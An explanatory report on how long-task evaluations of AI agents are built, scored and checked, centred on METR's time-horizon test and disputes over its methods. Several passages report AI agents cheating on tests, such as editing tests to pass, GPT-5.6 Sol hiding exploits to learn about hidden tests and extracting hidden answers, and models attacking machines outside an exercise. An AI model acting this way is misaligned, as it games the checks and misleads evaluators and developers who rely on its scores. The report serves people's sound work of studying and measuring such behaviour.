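# Independence and reproducibility in long-task evaluations of AI agents

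## How long-task tests of AI agents work, and what independence and reproducibility mean

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as reading files, running programs, searching the web, checking the results and trying again. A long-task test gives an agent a task that would take a skilled person hours or days and records whether the agent succeeds. Developers, the companies that build the models, run these tests on their own models. Government institutes, non-profit groups and commercial firms also run them. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

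Anyone who relies on a result has reason to ask how far the developer could shape it, and whether a second team, or the same team on another day, would have got the same number. People usually call these concerns "independence" and "reproducibility", but they use both words loosely.

### The parts of an agent test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Claude developer Anthropic, describes the simplest test of an AI model as a prompt, a response and some logic for grading the response. An agent test adds several parts, each of which can change the score.

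The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, carries out its tool requests, manages its memory of earlier steps and keeps calling it until the work ends. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks this loop into steps. The agent takes an observation from its environment, retrieves stored information that seems relevant, proposes an action, checks the action against any rules, and executes it. The action changes the environment and the memory, and the loop starts again. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a machine, a set of files, a website or a simulation of one. A budget limits the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), time, money and attempts that the agent may use. The scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether a run (one attempt at one task) succeeded.

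Anthropic distinguishes the "agent harness", the software around the model, from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that launches runs, records them and adds up the scores. A test of an agent tests the model and the agent harness together, and Anthropic reports that harness design substantially affects long coding work. Two teams that report testing the same model may therefore have tested different agents.

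### One task, from claim to report

Suppose an evaluator, meaning whoever designs or runs the test, wants to know whether a model can do software maintenance that would take a programmer most of a working day. The evaluator picks an open-source library that reads calendar files. The library stopped working when a package it depends on changed, and a skilled programmer new to the code needs about six hours to repair it.

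Designing a test starts with the claim it is meant to support, and the task comes after. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to settle why they are testing and then define exactly what they mean to measure. "Can repair unfamiliar code so that it works" and "can produce a repair that the library's maintainers would accept" are different claims, so they need different scorers. The guide mostly covers automated tests of models and leaves the added problems of agents, such as harness design, to other documents, but the same order applies to tests of agents.

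Next the evaluator writes the task. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts should independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, and that the instructions should make clear everything the scorer checks. If the scorer looks for the repaired library in a particular folder, the instructions have to name that folder, or an agent that repairs the library correctly can still fail by saving it elsewhere. The evaluator also prepares a reference solution, a working repair that passes every check, to show that the task is solvable and that the scorer accepts a correct answer.

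To get the six-hour figure, the evaluator pays programmers to do the repair and times them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists choices that affect such a human baseline: whether people have internet access, how long they get, what incentive they have to do well and how expert they are.

To set up the test, the evaluator puts the broken library on a fresh virtual machine and decides whether the agent may use the web. A real programmer would use it, but the maintainers' published fix may also be there, and an agent that finds it has shown only that it can search. This is one form of contamination, which is when tasks or answers reach the model through its training data or through a search during the test. The evaluator then chooses a harness and sets a budget, say eight hours of machine time and ten million tokens.

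Results also depend on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's best performance, for instance by rewording prompts, supplying better tools or training the model further on similar work. Too little elicitation makes a capable model look weak, but an evaluator who tunes the harness on the test tasks inflates the score by fitting the harness to those tasks. The AI Security Institute keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from the ones it uses for testing.

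During a run, the model requests a list of files, the harness returns it, the model opens one, and this continues for perhaps several hundred rounds. The harness saves everything in a transcript. Each run should start from a clean copy of the machine, because the model could otherwise use what earlier runs left behind. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier runs.

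When a run ends, the scorer examines the state of the machine, because a closing message from the agent saying that the library works is not evidence that it does. Scoring programs are cheap and consistent, but they can reject a valid repair that takes an unexpected form. Models used as scorers handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts vary and need calibrating against human judgment. Human experts are slow and expensive. For the calendar library, the evaluator might run tests that the agent never saw and ask an engineer to read the new code.

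Evaluators must decide how to count runs in which the agent cheats, meaning that it gains score by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules. For example, an agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test. The evaluator may count that run as a failure, discard it or run it again, and the choice affects the success rate. Anthropic advises evaluators to read transcripts, because a score alone does not show whether the agent made a real mistake or the scorer rejected good work.

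The last step is reporting the results, and the same runs can produce very different headline figures. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* runs succeed, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time therefore has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%. Across many tasks, an evaluator may report an average success rate or a time horizon, which is the task length (in human working time) at which the evaluator predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

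### What length adds

Most of this applies to short tests too, but length makes it harder, first because errors accumulate. Both Anthropic and Xu say that compounding mistakes make many-step work particularly difficult. Suppose one agent avoids a fatal mistake on 99.5% of its steps and a slightly better one does so on 99.8%. They succeed 90% and 96% of the time over 20 steps, but 37% and 67% of the time over 200. This model is too simple, because real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, but it shows why a small change to a prompt or a tool can matter much more in a long run. Chance can have a similarly large effect. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a run that happens to open the right file first may go quite differently from one that spends its first hour in the wrong package.

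Long runs also cost more in computing and staff time, so evaluators do fewer of them. The tasks themselves are scarce because somebody has to write each one, solve it, and pay people to attempt it for hours or days. Having fewer tasks widens the margin of error. If the true success rate is 50%, the 95% margin is about 4 percentage points either way with 500 short questions, and about 22 points with 20 long tasks run once each. Repeating the same 20 tasks narrows the part of that margin that comes from chance variation between runs, but the tasks may still be unrepresentative.

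Success is also harder to judge on a long task than on a short question, which often has one right answer. A six-hour repair may pass every test and still leave the code in a state that no maintainer would want. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a long research report is complete. Evaluators can fall back on grading only what a program can check, but the International Network warns that deciding to automate grading can shift a test towards things that are easy to score by machine and away from the ability the evaluator wanted to measure.

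### Getting the same result again

ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* gives short definitions of three terms for repeating a result. ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. Applied to the calendar library, its usage looks like this:

| Term | Team | Setup | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | Same | Same | The evaluator runs its own test again a week later and gets the same result. |
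| Reproducibility | Different | Same | A university team runs the evaluator's task, harness and scorer and gets the same result. |
| Replicability | Different | Its own | A university team writes its own repair tasks, builds its own harness and reaches the same conclusion about the model. |

A result can count as reproduced even if the numbers differ slightly. An earlier version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls for agreement within a tolerance that suits the kind of experiment, with no difference large enough to change the main claims. Agent tests need this tolerance because two identical sets of runs will rarely produce identical scores. Someone also needs to specify the tolerance, preferably before the second set of runs.

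Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes a chemistry textbook's formula for separating these kinds of variation: *R*² = *r*² + *L*². Here *r* is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of results within one laboratory, *L* is the standard deviation due to differences between laboratories, and *R* is the total standard deviation of results across laboratories. If one team's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and differences between teams add a standard deviation of 4, the total is 5. A team that only repeats its own test can't measure the variation between teams, however many runs it does.

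Publications use "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently, so readers should check how each one defines them. ACM once called a different team's success with the same setup "replicability", but swapped the two terms in 2020 to match other research communities, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. In *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, Barba (2018) sorted dozens of publications into those that treat the words as synonyms and two camps that give them opposite meanings. She placed the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology in the camp that ACM has since left. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (2025) still draws on the federation's usage, and defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies.

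The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) separates the two terms differently again. It defines reproducing a result as recomputing it from the same data with the same code, and it counts a study that collects new data as a replication even if the original team carries it out. By this definition, scoring the saved transcripts a second time would be reproduction, and running the agent again would be replication. The distinction is useful for agent tests, whatever the labels, because rescoring takes little effort and checks only the scorer, while a new run also captures chance variation in the model, the harness and the environment.

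### Independence as four questions

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard on the vocabulary of testing and certification, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. If an external body tests a product on the provider's behalf and under the provider's control, the standard classes the work as first-party, like the provider's own checks.

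AI testing is arranged in three broad ways. In developer testing, the company's own staff test the system. In contracted testing, the company hires someone else to test it on terms the two negotiate. In outside testing, an evaluator separate from the developer acts on its own initiative. The label "third-party" can obscure the differences between these. At a 2024 workshop, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three kinds of third-party evaluation at the company: recruiting external people to probe its models for risks, assessments by specialist partners such as government institutes, and research that adds to the available evaluation methods. OpenAI is involved in all three. How much control a developer has over testing depends on four separate questions.

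In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for external audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) hold that an auditor's payment should never depend on the result. They do not think this is enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favourable finding. Other industries often treat a single client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, a limit that could be hard to meet in a field with so few clients. Grants avoid this dependence on clients but are unpredictable. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the companies pay into a common fund, which would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, though the money would still come from the industry.

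**Who chooses the tasks and the setup?** A developer that chooses the tasks can pick ones its model does well. Even if the tasks are fixed, its choice of harness and budget can raise or lower the score. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating ones the company preselected, and to work in an environment where the company can neither watch nor influence the tests. The AI Security Institute says part of the value of independent evaluators is that they can choose which risks to examine.

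Only the developer has the model before release, so it can decide when an evaluator gets access, for how long, to which version, and with how much information about the model's training. Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually settle these terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees. An evaluator that tests only released products needs no such contract but has less access. If the developer withdraws a model version, a second team cannot reproduce tests that were run on it.

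**Who decides what is published?** If the developer can veto or edit the report, readers cannot tell whether it softened or removed bad news. There are good reasons to keep some material secret. According to the AI Security Institute's summary of a piece by Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian institute favours maximum transparency but would withhold material such as test questions on chemical weapons, which could help someone do harm or leak into a model's training data. Readers may judge the same omission differently depending on whether the evaluator or the developer chose it. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft without giving them a say over its conclusions.

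An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. It might take no money from the developer and write every task itself, but still need the developer's consent to publish.

Independence is also different from impartiality, which ISO/IEC defines as objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator that no developer controls may own shares in one, or may have raised its funds by warning that AI models are dangerous. A developer's internal team may grade fairly even though it reports to a manager who can cancel the test. Independence does not guarantee competence either. An independent evaluator with a poorly built harness may wrongly report that a model cannot repair the calendar library. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists methodological independence and added expertise as separate benefits of third-party assessment, and Brundage and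 colleagues require both.

A test can be independent without being reproducible. Suppose a group funded by charitable grants writes its own repair tasks, buys access to a public model like any other customer, and decides for itself what to publish. It runs each task once, keeps the tasks secret to prevent contamination, and does not describe its harness, so no other team can check the score. If the developer retires the model a month later, the group cannot repeat the test either.

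Suppose a developer publishes its tasks, harness, scorer and budget and keeps the model version available. A university team runs the whole package and gets a score within two points of the developer's, so the result is reproducible. But the developer had tried its model on 200 broken libraries and built the test from the 20 that the model repaired most reliably. That selection affects the university's score too, and a team that drew its own sample of libraries would probably get a lower score.

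## METR's time-horizon test

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and assesses the risks they pose. In March 2025, its researchers proposed the 50% time horizon to compare very different models on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

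Forecasters now use METR's chart of that trend to argue about how fast AI is improving. METR chooses the tasks, the harness and the budget, so no developer controls the test, although METR needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. It also publishes enough of its data that outsiders have recalculated the results and found much to dispute.

### Tasks and human timings

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks from three collections. SWAA supplies 66 short tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. HCAST supplies 157 longer ones, and RE-Bench supplies five optimisation problems from AI research. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Many are similar, so METR groups them into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks. According to its running results page, *Task-Completion Time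 Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR designs the tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a program can check.

To measure how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 5 hours. If nobody has completed a task while being timed, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

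METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five have measured human completion times. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, which it uses to pick a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The harness may be one of METR's own or a commercial product such as Claude Code. METR then runs the agent on a separate, larger test set.

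METR gives the agent six independent runs at each task, within a limit on tokens and time. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports about eight runs per task for the original procedure. METR then searches the transcripts for cheating, using keyword searches, language models and its own staff, and several people review what this finds before they settle the scores. Their decision can change a result greatly, as it did in METR's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish.

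All the runs together should take about a day, but in practice METR needs at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repair.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR now has a human time for every task and the agent's success rate on it. It fits a curve through these points, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

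Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly *p* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the bracket equals 1 − 3 = −2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. At this slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the agent's odds of success by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55.

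The same curve gives the 80% horizon. For *p* to equal 0.8, the exponential term must equal one quarter, so *b* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the task must be about one fifth as long as the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes. In METR's own formula, which uses natural logarithms, the same curve has a slope of about 0.87.

For each model, METR picks the *h* and *b* that make the agent's actual results most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has the influence of four unrelated tasks.

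METR calculates the 80% horizon from *h* and *b*, the two numbers that fix the whole curve, rather than measuring it separately. Results on very long tasks can therefore change it. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) about the method's limitations, points out that an agent that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because those gains flatten the whole curve.

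A horizon of 2 hours refers to tasks that take people about 2 hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success on tasks of that length is about 50% overall, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

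### The confidence interval

METR calculates a 95% interval for each horizon by bootstrapping, which resamples the existing data to estimate how much the horizon would vary with other data. METR draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and runs within each task the same way, then fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

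For most of the test's history, the interval has extended by a factor of about two in each direction. It gets much wider when an agent's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Suppose an agent passes nearly every task below four hours and fails some of the few tasks above eight. Some of the random draws will leave out most of those failures, and the curve fitted to them won't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. The lower end of the interval moves less because many shorter tasks constrain it.

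Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end extrapolates to tasks more than twice as long as any the agent attempted. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It reportedly put that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

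Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because all the models are tested on the same tasks and an unusually easy selection helps all of them. Even so, a METR author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The interval mostly measures replicability, meaning how much the estimate would change if METR drew a different set of similar tasks. It is less informative about repeatability, because if METR reran the same agent on the same 228 tasks, the two results would probably be much closer together than the interval implies.

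### New tasks and new software in January 2026

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, a faulty scorer or an easy way to cheat. METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built in 2023 to run its tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the AI Security Institute.

Changing both at once makes it hard to tell which change moved a result. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks under each piece of software:

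| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited those two models slightly better. On the new tasks, METR compared three models and found almost no difference. For example, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR was rerunning its own test with one part of the setup changed, which is an easier check to pass than reproduction by an outside team. The results still help in judging differences between teams. If a second team had measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 164 minutes where METR got 122, the gap would not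 be a good reason to think that either had made a mistake.

The change of tasks had larger effects. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals. But estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, although METR had to use the old estimates for the three earliest models to calculate this. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

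METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, and some models were too far behind the leaders on release to affect the trend. METR ran the new tasks on o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, using Vivaria, before the developer retired those two models. An evaluator that revises its test can therefore be unable to compare old and new models on the same scale because developers have withdrawn the old ones.

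The additional long tasks narrowed the intervals. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass almost all of it.

### How modelling choices move the estimates

The same results can give different horizons, depending on how the curve is fitted. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep slopes. This penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so the error had inflated their horizons.

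In a note published that month, a researcher at METR (2026) tried many other reasonable choices to see how much they mattered. Most of them lowered the horizons of recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the mistaken penalty | Recent models fall by up to 20% |
| Fit a different curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Use only the private tasks | Most models move by 5–10%; Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40% |
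| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Claude Opus 4.6 falls by perhaps 25–40% |
| Drop the family weights or the shortest tasks | Less than 10% |

The shape of the curve matters because agents sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial for them. METR's formula gives almost no chance of that, so a few such failures force the whole curve to flatten. The researcher showed how odd the result can be by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This imaginary agent is better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. (Its 80% horizon almost doubles, to over 2 hours.)

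The effect of errors in the human times is harder to measure. The researcher estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. With errors that large, many of the tasks listed as longest are probably overestimates, which makes the strongest agents look better than they are. To estimate the effect, the researcher added more error to the times, observed that the horizons rose, and projected the trend back to zero error. This extrapolates beyond the available data, so the researcher could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60% in the leading models' horizons.

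Using only private tasks and correcting for timing errors together reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure and roughly at the bottom of its published interval. METR's researcher considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

Outsiders have also examined the test's assumptions. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When a model crosses the 2-to-30-minute range, a modest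 improvement can look like a large jump on METR's chart.

### Disputes about the human timings

The Transformer article *Against the METR graph* objects that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of people drawn from its own peers. METR's author partly agrees, conceding that the best engineers, such as those at AI developers, would be faster than the people METR hired. METR also says that its times probably overstate what an expert needs on the job, because the people it times lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project. It recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer 2 hours.

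How much this matters depends on whether the test is used to measure the horizons or their trend. If METR's people took twice as long as they should have on every task, all the horizons would be double their correct length, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. METR's author similarly defends the test by saying that the project aimed to estimate the trend, and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered less.

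This defence depends on the timing errors being about the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test this. METR's author thinks such an error would make little difference to the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. But the same author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR has consistently misjudged their length, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

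The estimated task lengths contain at least one oddity. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the anonymous contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

People also disagree about how to treat failed human attempts. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, one could take this as evidence that the task needs more than six hours, and METR's author accepts that doing so would lengthen the measured tasks. METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lower them.

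### Disputes about the tasks

In 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, but the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong. With so few tasks, the results can look strange. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve below its results on the shorter tasks.

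The post's more serious criticism, about independence, is that METR publishes the topic of each task, so a developer could train its model on similar problems and raise its time horizon, even unintentionally, without ever seeing the tasks. METR has no complete answer. METR's author notes that developers can turn anything a program can grade into training material, and that they train their models extensively this way. To build graded tasks that didn't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would have to make them more realistic than the developers' own.

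Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out the tasks whose text and solutions are public. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of its five problems, the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, and METR thinks its success was genuine. That is plausible, but METR cannot inspect the training data, so it has to rely partly on Anthropic's word.

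METR's task selection may itself introduce bias. METR says it mostly makes tasks that current models cannot do but that models may manage in a year or two. The resulting suite reflects METR's expectations about where AI is heading, even though METR tries to make each task equally fair to people and machines.

The broadest complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their models handle real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds the METR-style horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than from METR's own measurements. The internal figures also come from the companies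 that built the models, and outsiders can't rerun the tasks behind them.

METR agrees that a gap exists. It originally found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and later found that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of a program scoring it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls the restriction to software and research tasks an important limitation of the original study. When METR applied its method to computer work that depends on reading a screen, it got horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Naam's data are strong evidence against reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of an employee's work, but much weaker evidence against METR's narrower claim about self-contained software tasks.

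### What an outsider can check

METR publishes its analysis code and the data behind the horizons, which let Fithian and ErnestScribbler recalculate them. Anyone can repeat METR's last step, calculating horizons from scores, and question its assumptions. The National Academies would call such a recalculation reproducing the result.

Other teams can rerun only about 15% of the test suite. METR has released the text and solutions of 34 tasks (one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench) and keeps the other 194 private to limit contamination. For the same reason, it asks that nobody train on the public tasks, and it tests openly released models on another company's servers only if the provider promises to keep no data. Claude Opus 4.6's results show that a model's performance on the public tasks may be a poor guide to its performance on the rest.

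Shared software makes the remaining work easier. A team that uses Inspect can run tasks in the same framework as METR and the AI Security Institute. METR has also released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that at least one government unit uses Hawk. Common tools remove one reason for two teams to get different results, but a team still needs the private tasks and has to choose its own prompts, budget and rules on cheating.

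A group that wanted an independent check on METR's conclusions would probably do better to write its own tasks, pay its own people to do them, and see whether it found a similar trend. That would be expensive. METR's author says that making the tasks and timing people cost so much that the team did the least work it could to get a solid result.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the test on 20 November 2026. The post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new suite has tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original, and it includes more open-ended work.

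Progress has continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR did not trust its previous suite to measure horizons as long as a working week.

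The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of them useful. They did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised how people evaluate AI, welcomed the more creative tasks but said much more work was needed.

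These tasks partly address the complaint about tidiness, but they are harder for others to check. When METR's staff decide whether a proposed evaluation would be useful to them, other researchers could read the same proposal and reasonably disagree, whereas a second team that reruns a scoring program can expect the same result.

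## GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three results

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest flagship model, shortly before its release. METR used the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and a simple harness called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with that harness. The horizon therefore depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating runs:

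| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The second and third figures are far above the suite's 30-hour ceiling. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

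METR concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It had no usable horizon, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are weaker evidence than a test METR ran itself. OpenAI was the company under evaluation and also had to approve METR's post, and a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

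METR relied on a developer's information again in November, when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check (METR, 2026). Its main evidence was the model's performance on one task and what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

### What counts as cheating

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

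Few people would dispute those two cases, but others are harder. Suppose an agent repairing the calendar library finds the maintainers' own fix in a folder of downloaded packages that the evaluator forgot to clear. The instructions don't cover such files, and a working programmer would be glad to find one. Whether the agent has cheated depends on what the task's author expected, which a grader may have to guess.

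The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating somewhat differently, as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal in a way the task was not meant to permit. AISI applies this definition to cybersecurity tests in which the agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. It counts attempts whether or not they work. An agent that probes the scoring software, learns nothing and then solves the task honestly has cheated by AISI's definition, but arguably not by METR's, which requires an improvement in the score. The two groups could therefore report different cheating rates for the same transcripts, even if they agreed about everything the agent did.

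Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the exercise. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more. If so, an evaluator can't estimate a correction from older models and apply it to a new one.

### How the scoring rule changes the horizon

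Suppose an agent makes 20 runs on tasks that take people between 8 and 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 6, cheats in 8 and fails in 6. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Discarding the cheating runs leaves 6 successes out of 12, or 50%. Counting them as successes gives 14 out of 20, or 70%.

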